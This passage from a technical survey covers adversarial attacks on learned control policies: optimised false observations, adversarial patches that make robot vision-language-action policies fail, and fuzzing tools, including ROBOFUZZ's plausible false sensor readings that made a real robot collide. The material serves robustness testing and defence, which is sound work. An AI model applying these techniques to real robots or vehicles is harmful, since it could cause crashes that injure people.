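Value-guided attacks take later rewards into account by using an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s. They search for the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest Q in the true state. Many training methods produce such an estimate in a second network, known as the critic. Others, including the widely used PPO, produce only an estimate V(s) of how good a state is. Zhang and colleagues object to choosing a false observation ŝ to lower V(ŝ) instead, because V(ŝ) measures how good it would be to be in the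 false state, not how bad the resulting action is in the true one. Their own attack, Robust Sarsa, doesn't need the training critic. It learns a new Q from the fixed policy's actions and the recorded rewards, and penalises the estimate if a tiny change of action alters it sharply, since such an estimate would mislead the attacker's search. Even a perfect Q of this kind assumes that the policy will see true observations from the next step onwards, so the attack doesn't plan one false observation to prepare for another.

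A trained attacker can plan in this way. Because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, Zhang and colleagues (2021) could use PPO to train a second neural network that outputs a change to each observation. The network's reward was the negative of the policy's. This attack, usually known as SA-RL, treats the policy as a black box and learns from the rewards, so it needs no gradients from the policy, but it needs many episodes. It is hard to scale to images because the attacking network would have to learn which of thousands of pixel values to change at every step.

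*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits this task in two. In its attack, PA-AD, a "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find the observation in B(s) that pushes it furthest that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has a far smaller problem than a network that must generate whole images. Sun and colleagues prove that some strongest attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so a director that finds the best directions yields the strongest attack.

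The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for PPO policies that control simulated walking robots. The results are dated but are still the clearest side-by-side comparison of these attacks. Each figure is the average reward over 50 episodes, and all attacks in a row have the same budget.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
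| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Attacks that look further ahead do more damage in almost every task. Ant lost only about 7% of its reward to random noise, but its reward fell to around zero under Robust Sarsa. The trained attackers pushed the reward below zero, which in this task means moving away from the goal. The exception is HalfCheetah, where SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. Sun and colleagues' proof concerns the best solution to the director's training problem, but no proof guarantees that a given training run will find it.

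With images, the gap between the two trained attackers was much wider. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PA-AD brought a DQN policy down to −21, while SA-RL left it at 20 after the same number of training steps. Huang and colleagues' objective brought it to −10. The budget was 0.0002 of the brightness range, far too small a change to register in an 8-bit image.

### Why the largest change of action may do little harm

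The braking vehicle shows how a short-sighted attack can go wrong. Suppose the vehicle is 22 m from the obstacle and the attacker, again with a budget of 7 m, always makes the change that most alters the present action. Given the true reading, the vehicle would hold its speed. The attacker therefore subtracts 7 m, because the resulting reading of 15 m makes the vehicle brake as hard as it can, and no other reading changes the action more. The vehicle then stops 12 m short of the obstacle, which makes a collision impossible. The best attacker leaves the reading at 22 m unchanged and gives false readings only in the last 15 m.

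A recent experiment found that action errors caused by false camera images can do more harm than random errors of the same size. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action policy, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They pasted a computed patch into the simulated camera images for a short time, removed it, and checked whether the policy could still finish its task from wherever the robot had ended up. For comparison, they gave the robot random action errors that matched the size of the patch's errors at each step. After five blocks of actions, or two seconds, the policy could still finish 89.9% of episodes with the random errors but only 36.2% with the patch.

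Errors that always pointed in one direction, chosen at random for each episode, left 87.0% of episodes recoverable, so persistence alone doesn't explain the difference either. Covering part of the picture doesn't explain it, since a random patch in the same place left 95.7% recoverable. The comparison covers only 69 episodes of one set of tasks, but a gap of more than 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. The difference evidently depends on where the errors take the robot. Switching off an attack after two seconds may therefore be too late.

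### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who can falsify only a few observations has to decide when to use them. The planning problem hardly changes. Write U(s, ŝ, V) for the average inside the Bellman operator, and let Vₖ(s) be the lowest return the attacker can force with k false observations left. Then

Vₖ(s) = min{U(s, s, Vₖ), min over ŝ in B(s) of U(s, ŝ, Vₖ₋₁)}

The attacker can either let the true observation through and keep all k false ones for later, or use one now. For the braking vehicle with a budget of 7 m, five false readings do no harm, six cause an impact at 3.2 m/s, seven cause one at 4.5 m/s, and an eighth makes no difference. The false readings also have to be consecutive. If a single true reading gets through at 14 m, the vehicle starts to brake there and stops in time, however many false readings the attacker has left.

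Real policies are less clear-cut, and 2026 measurements on policies with memory show how much an attack's effect depends on its timing. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop. Such agents keep a running internal description of the scene and update it with each new image. The benchmark includes four simulated control tasks in which the attacker falsifies only some of the images. The following scores are for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, under an attack that lowers its critic's estimate. Each score is a share of the maximum return, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.12 of the brightness range.

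| Images falsified | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.678 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.737 |
| Every second image | 0.678 |
| Every fourth image | 0.890 |
| Every sixth image | 0.940 |

Random noise in every image gave a score of 0.912, so an attack on every sixth image did no more harm than noise. The early attack did more harm than the late one, although both used the same number of false images. The benchmark's explanation is that early errors stay in the agent's internal description and distort later decisions. That is plausible, but an early attack also leaves more time for a bad position to reduce the reward, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects. In the sparse attacks, true images seem to correct the internal description if enough of them arrive between the false ones.

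A fixed schedule like "every fourth image" is also weak because it ignores what is happening. An attacker who waits for critical moments should do more damage with the same number of false images. Zhang and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues had already studied attacks on selected time steps in 2017. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn when to attack if it is penalised for each falsification.

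### Leading the system to a chosen place

So far the attacker has wanted only to reduce the return. To lead the system to a particular state, the attacker needs a different reward, such as 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. The rest of the planning problem stays the same because the policy is still fixed.

In practice the work usually falls into two parts. A planner decides which action a† would bring the system closer to the attacker's goal, and a search then looks for the observation that produces it:

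ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − a†‖

The search can fail because the attacker can obtain only actions that some observation in B(s) triggers. The braking vehicle has only two actions, but an attacker with a budget of 7 m can still choose when braking starts, at any metre from 22 m down to 8 m. This lets the attacker make the vehicle stop 12 m short of the obstacle, stop right against it, or hit it.

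Lin and colleagues' 2017 attack followed this two-part pattern, using a generative model to plan how to lure a game-playing policy into a chosen state. PA-AD works similarly when the policy is deterministic, since its director selects a target action and its actor searches for an observation that triggers it. The billboard attack by Patel and colleagues, which drew a simulated car onto a chosen path, also belongs in this group.

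*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that drives a robot's vision-language-action policy towards an action of the attacker's choice whenever the patch is in view. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, makes the patch look natural. The attacker computes the patch either from the policy's gradients or by submitting images and instructions and observing the resulting actions. Inducing one action is a more modest aim than steering the robot to a chosen destination. Patel's attacker recomputed the desired steering angle at every step, but a patch that always induces the same action can't correct the robot's course.

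### World-model agents

Attacks on agents with a world model became a separate research topic in 2026. These agents are harder to attack one image at a time, because they combine each false image with what they have stored from earlier ones. But an attacker who knows the parameters can target the agent's internal description of the scene and its prediction of what comes next, in addition to the policy's output and the critic's estimate.

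*ARB4WM* compares these targets on four world-model agents from the Dreamer family and 20 simulated tasks. Half the tasks involve a robot arm, and the rest involve balancing, walking and similar movements. For each of the 80 pairs of agent and task, the benchmark records which attack did the most harm. Lowering the critic's estimate came first in 32 pairs (40%), and making the choice of action as uncertain as possible came first in 28 (35%). Pushing the distribution of actions away from the true one, essentially the maximal action difference attack, came first in 12 (15%). The attacks on the internal description and on the predictions came first in 4 pairs each.

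The success of the attack on the critic is surprising because it lowers V for the false image, the method that Zhang and colleagues criticised in 2020. Their criticism still holds logically, since a Dreamer agent's critic doesn't choose its actions at run time either. But the critic and the part that chooses actions use the same internal description, so an image that greatly lowers the critic's estimate probably distorts the choice of actions too. Because the critic estimates long-term return, the attack may also target features that matter beyond the next step.

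*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a stronger attack on this idea. It first runs the critic attack on 600 images from ordinary operation of a DreamerV3 agent and collects the resulting changes to the images. Each change consists of 12,288 numbers, but 32 basic patterns capture the most important parts. During the attack, CIVA only sets how strongly to apply each pattern, and it varies these strengths smoothly from one image to the next so that the changes add up in the agent's memory.

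On a simulated walking task, CIVA reduced the reward by 26.07%, compared with 12.61% for the critic attack that perturbed all pixels separately and 6.90% for 32 random patterns. PA-AD changed the distribution of actions more than any other attack, with a KL divergence of 1.35 against 1.13 for CIVA, but reduced the reward by only 17.38%. In Pong, CIVA reduced the score from 21 to 3, and PA-AD reduced it to 17. PA-AD's weaker results don't contradict Sun and colleagues' proof, which assumes a policy without memory and a fully trained director.

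One older attack, which adds the same precomputed pattern to every image, did nearly as well as CIVA on the walking task, where it cut the reward by 23.25%. In Pong it cut the reward by only 14.29%. These figures come from five episodes per attack, and the attacks began only at step 200 of 1,000, so the exact order of the weaker ones means little. *ARB4WM* found much heavier losses than CIVA's 26% on several agents and tasks, but the set-ups differ too much to show which result is more typical.

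### Robot policies that follow instructions

Researchers usually measure vision-language-action policies by the share of tasks the robot completes. Some recent versions, called world-action models, also learn to predict how the scene will change. Their designers had hoped this would make them more robust and might let a safety monitor check an action against the predicted scene.

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that small changes to the camera image can make a robot fail at its tasks. The attacker intercepts the image each time the robot plans its next block of movements, and searches for a change within the budget that moves the planned actions as far as possible from the original ones. Like the maximal action difference attack, this search ignores the actions' later consequences, yet it reduced one model's success rate in simulation from 96.5% to 43.1%. The attacker didn't need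 the model's parameters, because the search works by submitting images and comparing the resulting actions. Changes computed on one variant of the model did almost as much harm to others, within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of a direct attack.

An attacker without access to the data link can place a patch in the scene. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed a 25 cm by 25 cm patch that lies on the table beneath one of the objects the robot has to handle. They had the parameters of one world-action model, FastWAM, and chose the patch's colours to make the network's last internal values before the action differ as much as possible from those without the patch. They used ten tasks at once, with random rotation, brightness and contrast, and rendered the patch correctly for both of the robot's cameras, including when an object hides part of it.

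The patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 32.5%. A random patch cut it to 62.25%, so about half the damage came from putting an unfamiliar square on the table and the rest from the computed colours. The same patch, computed without any access to a second model, LaWAM, cut that model's success rate from 99% to about 37%, while a random patch left it at 92.25%. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore not protect its owner from this attack. The attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the patch beneath that object, without recomputing the patch.

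All these results come from simulators, and the patch attacker needed data that a real intruder would have to estimate, such as the exact positions of the cameras and objects. Research has begun to relax such assumptions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), for instance, considers an attacker who must design the patch after seeing only the first few images of a run.

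### How a weak attack makes a policy look robust

The policy's return under the strongest attacker can't be higher than its return under any attack the assessor has tried. A low return under any one attack therefore proves that the policy is vulnerable, but the failure of an attack doesn't prove that the policy is safe. For example, the braking vehicle would appear perfectly safe if it were tested only with the maximal action difference attack, although seven well-chosen false readings make it crash.

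Early papers contain several such near misses. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a policy for a two-legged walking robot earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack and 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack, a loss of 3%. The Robust Sarsa attack reduced the same policy's reward to 914 with the same budget.

Training a policy to resist false observations doesn't remove the problem. Sun and colleagues took an Ant policy hardened by Zhang and colleagues' method and tested it against attacks that differed only in foresight. The policy earned a reward of 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under maximal action difference, so that attack appeared to help it. It still earned 2,511 under SA-RL, until then the strongest attack, and would have been judged robust on that result. PA-AD reduced its reward to −1,296.

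An attack with a good objective can still be weak if its settings are poor. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for good settings automatically. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. The search covers the method of attack, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the budget. Against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, it raised the normalised loss of reward to 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random settings and 0.497 for another automated search. On 20 control tasks it reached 0.682, compared with 0.352 and 0.319 respectively. The best method of attack differed between the two groups of tasks, so an assessor who used only one method would have underestimated the danger in at least one group.

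Part of that gain may come from larger changes to the images, because the program can vary the budget for those changes. For an assessment, it would be better to fix the budget in the threat model and search over the other settings. The search also took more computing time than its rivals, about 106 minutes on Atari compared with 77 for the rival search.

Several simple checks can expose a weak attack. An attack that does no better than random noise of the same size has probably failed for technical reasons. More search steps should make no difference once an attack has converged. Zhang and colleagues checked this in 2020 by going from 10 steps to 50 on their most robust Atari policies, and the rewards didn't fall further. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of attackers against each policy and reported the lowest reward that any of them caused. They also trained each policy 21 times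 and reported the one with median robustness, since a single training run can produce an unusually robust or fragile policy by luck.

The assessor can also test the attack by giving it an unlimited budget. No policy that depends on images can do well against an attacker who may show it anything, so if the return stays high, the attack program is faulty and its results at smaller budgets cannot be trusted.

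## Fuzzing a policy as a black box

Most of the attacks in the previous section relied on the policy's parameters or its scores for each possible action. Fuzzing requires neither, so a team can use it on a policy that it bought and cannot inspect.

### The loop and what it mutates

A fuzzer starts with a pool of valid inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, changes it slightly (a mutation) and runs the policy on the result for a whole episode. An oracle, a rule that defines failure, then checks the run. If the run failed, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding. Otherwise, it uses feedback from the run to determine whether to add the mutated input to the pool. The loop repeats until it reaches a time limit, which is usually 12 hours in research.

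Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where the input may be a file and the failure is a program crash. Those fuzzers usually use code coverage as feedback, adding an input to the pool if it makes the program execute lines that no earlier input reached. Code coverage doesn't work for a neural network, which performs much the same calculations on every input. Fuzzers for policies therefore need other feedback, and much of the research concerns what it should be. Researchers still use the word "crash", but for any serious failure, such as a collision or a fall.

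Fuzzing a policy can refer to two different kinds of test. Most published tools mutate the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars on a road, and then let the episode run without further changes. The sensor readings stay accurate throughout, so a crash means the policy handles a real situation badly. Other tools mutate the sensor readings while the real situation stays as it was, which tests how the policy responds to false inputs.

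If a fuzzer raises the braking vehicle's starting speed to 13 m/s, the vehicle still begins to brake at 15 m but now needs 16.9 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4.4 m/s even though every reading is true. Its developers can fix this by making the braking threshold depend on speed. If the fuzzer instead keeps the speed at 10 m/s and feeds the vehicle false readings, the vehicle can also hit the obstacle, and no threshold helps against an attacker who can report any distance.

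A team worried about attackers has reason to run both kinds of test. An attacker who can arrange the scene may be able to recreate a bad starting situation without falsifying any sensor readings. A starting situation where the policy only just avoids a crash is probably also a good one in which to falsify a few readings.

### MDPFuzz

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presented a fuzzer that mutates starting situations and works on many kinds of policy. It needs only the sequence of states the policy passes through and the total reward. An outsider who doesn't know the original reward can usually construct one, for example from the distances between vehicles.

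The fuzzer leaves the rest of the episode unchanged because a change halfway through could produce a sequence of events that never happens in the world. Its oracle checks for crashes rather than strange decisions because a policy can often recover from a bad decision. Pang and colleagues ran a driving policy 1,000 times for 100 frames each and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing 1% of the frames never caused a collision, forcing 10% caused one in 2.3% of runs, and forcing half caused one in only 11.5%. These errors were random, though, and in the robot experiment with a computed patch, well-chosen errors did far more harm than random ones of the same size, so the figures don't show that the policy would withstand an attack.

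MDPFuzz first spends two hours running the policy from random starts to fill the pool. Each seed gets an "energy", which sets how often the fuzzer picks it. To measure the energy, the fuzzer runs the policy from the seed and from a slightly changed copy, and divides the difference between the two total rewards by the size of the change:

energy = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Suppose the braking vehicle's reward is the distance left when it stops. Starting at 5 m/s, it stops 12.5 m short of the obstacle, and at 5.1 m/s, about 12.4 m short, which gives an energy of about 1. At 11 and 11.1 m/s, the distances are 2.90 m and 2.68 m, which gives an energy of 2.2. The fuzzer therefore picks the faster start about twice as often.

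A mutated start that doesn't cause a crash joins the pool if its reward is lower than that of the seed it came from. A start at 12 m/s leaves only 0.6 m, so it joins. A further mutation to 12.5 m/s then causes a collision at 2.5 m/s. By keeping starts with lower rewards, the fuzzer reaches the failure in small steps.

A mutated start also joins the pool if it leads to a sequence of states unlike the earlier ones. Comparing a new sequence with every stored one is slow, and took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000. MDPFuzz instead estimates how densely the earlier sequences fill the space of possible sequences. Because each state depends only on the one before it, the density of a whole sequence breaks up into single steps:

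p(s₀, s₁, …) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The fuzzer therefore needs two density estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves that the fuzzer adjusts as new sequences arrive. The check takes a quarter of a second, regardless of how many sequences came before. The fuzzer treats a sequence as new if its density is below a threshold. In one illustration, the threshold was 0.01 and a sequence with a density of 0.008 joined the pool. After the fuzzer updated its estimates, the sequence's density rose to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer counted as new.

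In 12 hours, MDPFuzz tried some 3,500 mutated starts on a driving policy that had won a track of a driving competition, and found about 162 collisions. It found at least 80 crashes on average in each of the other four cases, which included a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Pang and colleagues reported that the fuzzer found more crashes with the density estimate than without it. On ACAS Xu, the version guided by reward alone ran out of seeds soon after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes.

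### What the replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion about the density estimate. They found serious bugs in the original program. In a multi-agent navigation game, for example, the pool filled up with final states, so later tests started from games that were already over. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

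After they repaired these bugs, the version without the density estimate found more faults in three of the four cases they re-ran, all except the driving simulator CARLA. They then reimplemented both versions from the published description and compared them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method. The version without the density estimate found at least as many faults on every task. It found 175% more on average on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA.

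Lost computing time can't explain this result, because each method ran the same number of tests. The estimate also more than doubled the total computing time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of settings and found none that would justify using the estimate. The results support keeping only the simple parts of MDPFuzz, energy and reward.

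Both versions beat purely random testing on six of the seven tasks. They tied with it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which the policy failed from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. A guided search should have been able to exploit this, and it's not clear why it didn't.

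### A cheaper measure of novelty

The replication counts against one way of measuring novelty, and others exist. CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, describe, uses two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains to reproduce its output T(s) on every state the fuzzer meets. The remaining error of its own output P(s) serves as the measure of novelty:

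E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The error is small for familiar states, because the second network was trained on similar ones, and large for unfamiliar states. CureFuzz averages this error over the episode and combines it with a low reward and a sensitivity score to set a seed's energy. The calculation took about 0.01 seconds or less per test, compared with up to a second for MDPFuzz's density estimate.

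In tests by He and colleagues, CureFuzz found 658 crashes on BipedalWalker, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz. For a driving policy in CARLA, CureFuzz found 295 and MDPFuzz found 120. The researchers compared CureFuzz with the original MDPFuzz but not with random testing.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers and random testing on three tasks, giving each method 12 hours per run and five runs per task. The tasks were MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; BipedalWalker; and driving in CARLA. They chose policies that rarely fail, with failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% from random starts.

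Some mutated starts are impossible for any policy, such as a braking vehicle that starts 12 m from the obstacle at 13 m/s. To exclude these, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, separately trained policy completed the same test. The table gives the average number of unique crashes and how many groups of similar behaviour they formed when the recorded runs were clustered automatically.

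| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker groups | CARLA groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |

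G-Model generates unusual starts with a diffusion model, SeqDivFuzz cuts a run short if it resembles earlier ones, and QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour. MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks, but Kang and colleagues used an updated version in response to the replication, so this result does not support the original density estimate. CureFuzz, which had easily beaten the original MDPFuzz, now found fewer crashes than random testing on every task. Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to the computation needed to train its networks and partly to the way it discards seeds. On MountainCar and BipedalWalker, it ran out of seeds well before the 12 hours were over.

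Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it wastes no time between tests. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,400. MDPFuzz beat random testing despite running fewer tests on every task, so speed can't explain that result, although Kang and colleagues credit MDPFuzz's lead largely to its speed. On BipedalWalker, 3.3% of MDPFuzz's tests caused a valid crash, compared with 1.8% of the random ones, so the guidance must have helped. QDFuzz had an even higher crash rate, 5.6%, but ran less than a third as many tests as random testing.

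The CARLA result is less certain. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes, but the standard deviation was about 160 over only five runs, so some runs were probably no better than random testing. A team that can do only one 12-hour run on a compute-heavy simulator can't count on finding the average number of crashes.

### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

A team may have learned less than its count of unique crashes suggests. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if they come from different seeds or follow different paths, so thousands of "unique" crashes may have one cause. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two groups, while random testing found about half as many crashes, which fell into six groups. G-Model's 188 crashes there fell into the most groups.

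Kang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the number of crashes found and their diversity. Their figures support this for CARLA but not for BipedalWalker, where the three methods that found the most crashes also found the most varied ones. SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker came from unusually varied starts but formed only two groups of behaviour, so varied inputs don't guarantee varied failures. The replication is consistent with the CARLA result. In its projections of the faults for CARLA and the navigation game, random testing covered a wide area, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters.

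Different methods rarely found crashes from the same seeds. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method has blind spots and sensibly recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one that looks for diversity. But a small overlap is weak evidence of blind spots if a task has a huge number of possible failures, because two runs of the same fuzzer might also overlap very little. An assessor can check this by running one fuzzer twice and measuring the overlap.

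### When the reward gives no guidance

Reward feedback works only if some successful runs score worse than others. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that in Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, every successful test earns the same reward. The braking vehicle would have the same problem if its reward were 1 for stopping in time and 0 for a collision. The starts at 5 m/s and 12 m/s would both score 1, so the reward would not lead the fuzzer towards 12.5 m/s.

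Lin and colleagues instead test the hardest situations first and spread the remaining tests evenly. People can often tell from the task what will be hard, such as a high starting speed or more vehicles on the road. The even spread is necessary because a policy may succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. If earlier tests lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test goes near 1, which is farthest from any of them, and the one after that near 0.5. This method took less than half the effort of random testing. Lin and colleagues found that some failures fill whole blocks of the input space, which testers can locate using their knowledge of the task. Other failures are isolated points that only the even spread can find.

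A developer who has kept the training records can also use them to choose which starting points to test. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on the recorded observations, actions and rewards, including a surrogate for the policy's choice of action. The model generates several episodes from each candidate starting point and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The simulator then runs only the most promising candidates. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of this search found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best competing versions on three tasks: parking, keeping a humanoid robot upright and driving a small car.

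Such a search can also aim explicitly for diversity. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a method with two separate objectives: a test's predicted likelihood of causing a failure, and how much it differs from the other selected tests. This prevents the search from using all its tests on variants of the most likely failure.

### Using the crashes for repair and monitoring

Developers can train the policy further on the crashes that a fuzzer has found. Pang and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu, labelling the dangerous moments by hand with the right action. A 12-hour fuzzing campaign found 139 crashes before this training and 29 after it, while the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts was practically unchanged.

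Kang and colleagues got more mixed results on BipedalWalker, the only task on which they tested repair. To repair the policy, they mixed steps from the crashes with ordinary training data and gave the crash steps ten times the weight. After a repair using QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes. But the repaired policy failed from 1.9% of 1,000 random starts, compared with 1.6% for the original, and most of those failures were from starts that the original had handled. The difference of three failures in 1,000 could be chance. Still, a policy evidently isn't always safer overall when one fuzzer finds fewer crashes in it.

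The choice of crashes used to repair the policy mattered more than their number. After a repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more crashes than before. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes in this experiment, but repairing the policy with them reduced the number that each of the six methods found by 2% to 80%. A team should therefore test a repaired policy both on ordinary starts and with a different fuzzer from the one that supplied the crashes.

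Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns of failure during operation. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the last 25 steps before a fall from 25 steps of a successful walk. It was right at least 93% of the time, even on crashes found by fuzzers it hadn't trained on, and gave false alarms in at most about 5% of cases. This is easier than it appears, because a robot in its last 25 steps before a fall may already be losing its balance. The result doesn't establish how early a monitor could warn of a fall, or whether it would work if its observations were false.

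### Fuzzing the sensor readings

The same loop can search for damaging false readings. Suppose a fuzzer adds an independent random error of up to 7 m in either direction to each of the braking vehicle's readings. A collision requires six consecutive false readings above 15 m, at true distances from 15 m down to 10 m. Every earlier reading must also be above 15 m, because otherwise the vehicle would brake early and avoid the collision. Multiplying the probabilities gives a collision about once in 9,100 drives.

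Feedback makes the search much faster. The fuzzer starts with true readings, redraws at random the error of one of the 14 readings taken between 22 m and 9 m, and keeps the change only if the vehicle stops closer to the obstacle. A false reading at 15 m reduces the 5 m margin by 1 m, so the fuzzer keeps it. It then needs a false reading at 14 m, and so on. It finds the collision after about 310 drives on average, without being given the threshold.

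On a real system, the readings must also get past any check for implausible values. Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, first tried Radamsa, a general-purpose software fuzzer, on a cleaning robot that avoids obstacles using an ultrasonic distance sensor. Radamsa produced sequences such as 26, 128, 5 and 16 cm, which the robot's control program rejected because real distances don't change so abruptly.

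They then designed ROBOFUZZ, which replaces true readings with false ones that form a plausible pattern. A distance that shrinks steadily suggests a wall, one that shrinks and then grows suggests a pet running away, and one that suddenly jumps and then shrinks again suggests a door that has slid open. ROBOFUZZ monitors the robot and switches from the true pattern to a false one when the switch would do harm. For instance, when the robot approaches a wall and the distance falls below 20 cm, ROBOFUZZ supplies growing distances, as if the obstacle were moving away, and the robot keeps going.

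Wang and colleagues tested this on a real robot in two rooms joined by an automatic sliding door. The attacker could read and replace the sensor values over the robot's network connection. The attacker's goal was either to make the robot collide, which they counted as coming within 5 cm of an obstacle, or to keep it out of the second room by making the open door look like a wall. They ran 30 trials for each method and goal.

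| Method | Collision | Kept out of the second room |
|---|---|---|
| Radamsa | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| False readings at random times | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ROBOFUZZ | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The random method also used harmful readings, such as 60 cm instead of 10 cm, so the gap is mostly due to timing. An assessor who injected false readings at random moments would have rated this robot far safer than it was. The experiment is also valuable because it used a real robot. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots. Among those that focused on the test environment, it counted 43 on simulation and only 13 on real-world tests.

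ROBOFUZZ provides limited evidence about learned policies for two reasons. The robot followed a written control program, not a trained network, and the researchers worked out the harmful patterns themselves by studying how the program responds to obstacles. The tool controls when a pattern is used but doesn't discover new ones by mutation and feedback. A trained policy may have weaknesses that nobody would think of, and finding them requires a search. Plausible patterns are still relevant to learned policies. For the braking vehicle, false readings of 16, 17 and 18 m after a true 16 m would look like a car ahead that is pulling away.

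Driving software allows similar tests. *FuzzSense* (2025) describes a framework that changes a simulated LiDAR scan in every frame, varying the distance and position of the change. When the change appeared close ahead in the vehicle's path, the software detected an object there and braked. The paper tests the method on one piece of software and gives no success rate.

### How a fuzzing campaign can mislead

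Tests that no policy could pass make a policy look worse than it is. Kang and colleagues' check with a second policy removes them, but it also removes hard tests that a better policy could pass, because the second policy sometimes fails too (from 2.5% of random starts in CARLA). The check doesn't suit falsified readings, because a test is still valid if a false reading deceives both policies. That finding is more serious, since replacing the policy wouldn't help. The threat model has to set the limits for falsified readings, so a test is invalid if no attacker could present those readings in that situation.

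Duplicates inflate the results. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier searches started from failures recorded during training and could return them as new. Those records may also be out of date, because the policy kept improving after the tests. When the researchers re-ran 4,547 recorded parking tests with the final policy, 71 recorded failures passed and 20 recorded passes failed, so the final policy's failure rate was 1.4%, not the recorded 2.6%. A crash may also depend on chance. Other vehicles in CARLA turn at random at junctions, so the same start may lead to a crash once and never again. A team should rerun every crash before reporting it.

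A wrong oracle can report failures that didn't happen or miss ones that did. Kang and colleagues counted a CARLA run as a crash if the vehicle collided or failed to reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that waited safely behind an obstacle may count as a crash. Pang and colleagues counted only collisions, so a car that never moved would pass every test. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes other kinds of oracle. A metamorphic oracle compares two runs that ought to match, such as the same road in sun and in rain, and a differential oracle compares several systems on the same input. Both help when nobody can specify the right behaviour in advance, but they can flag harmless differences, as the forced-steering experiment showed.

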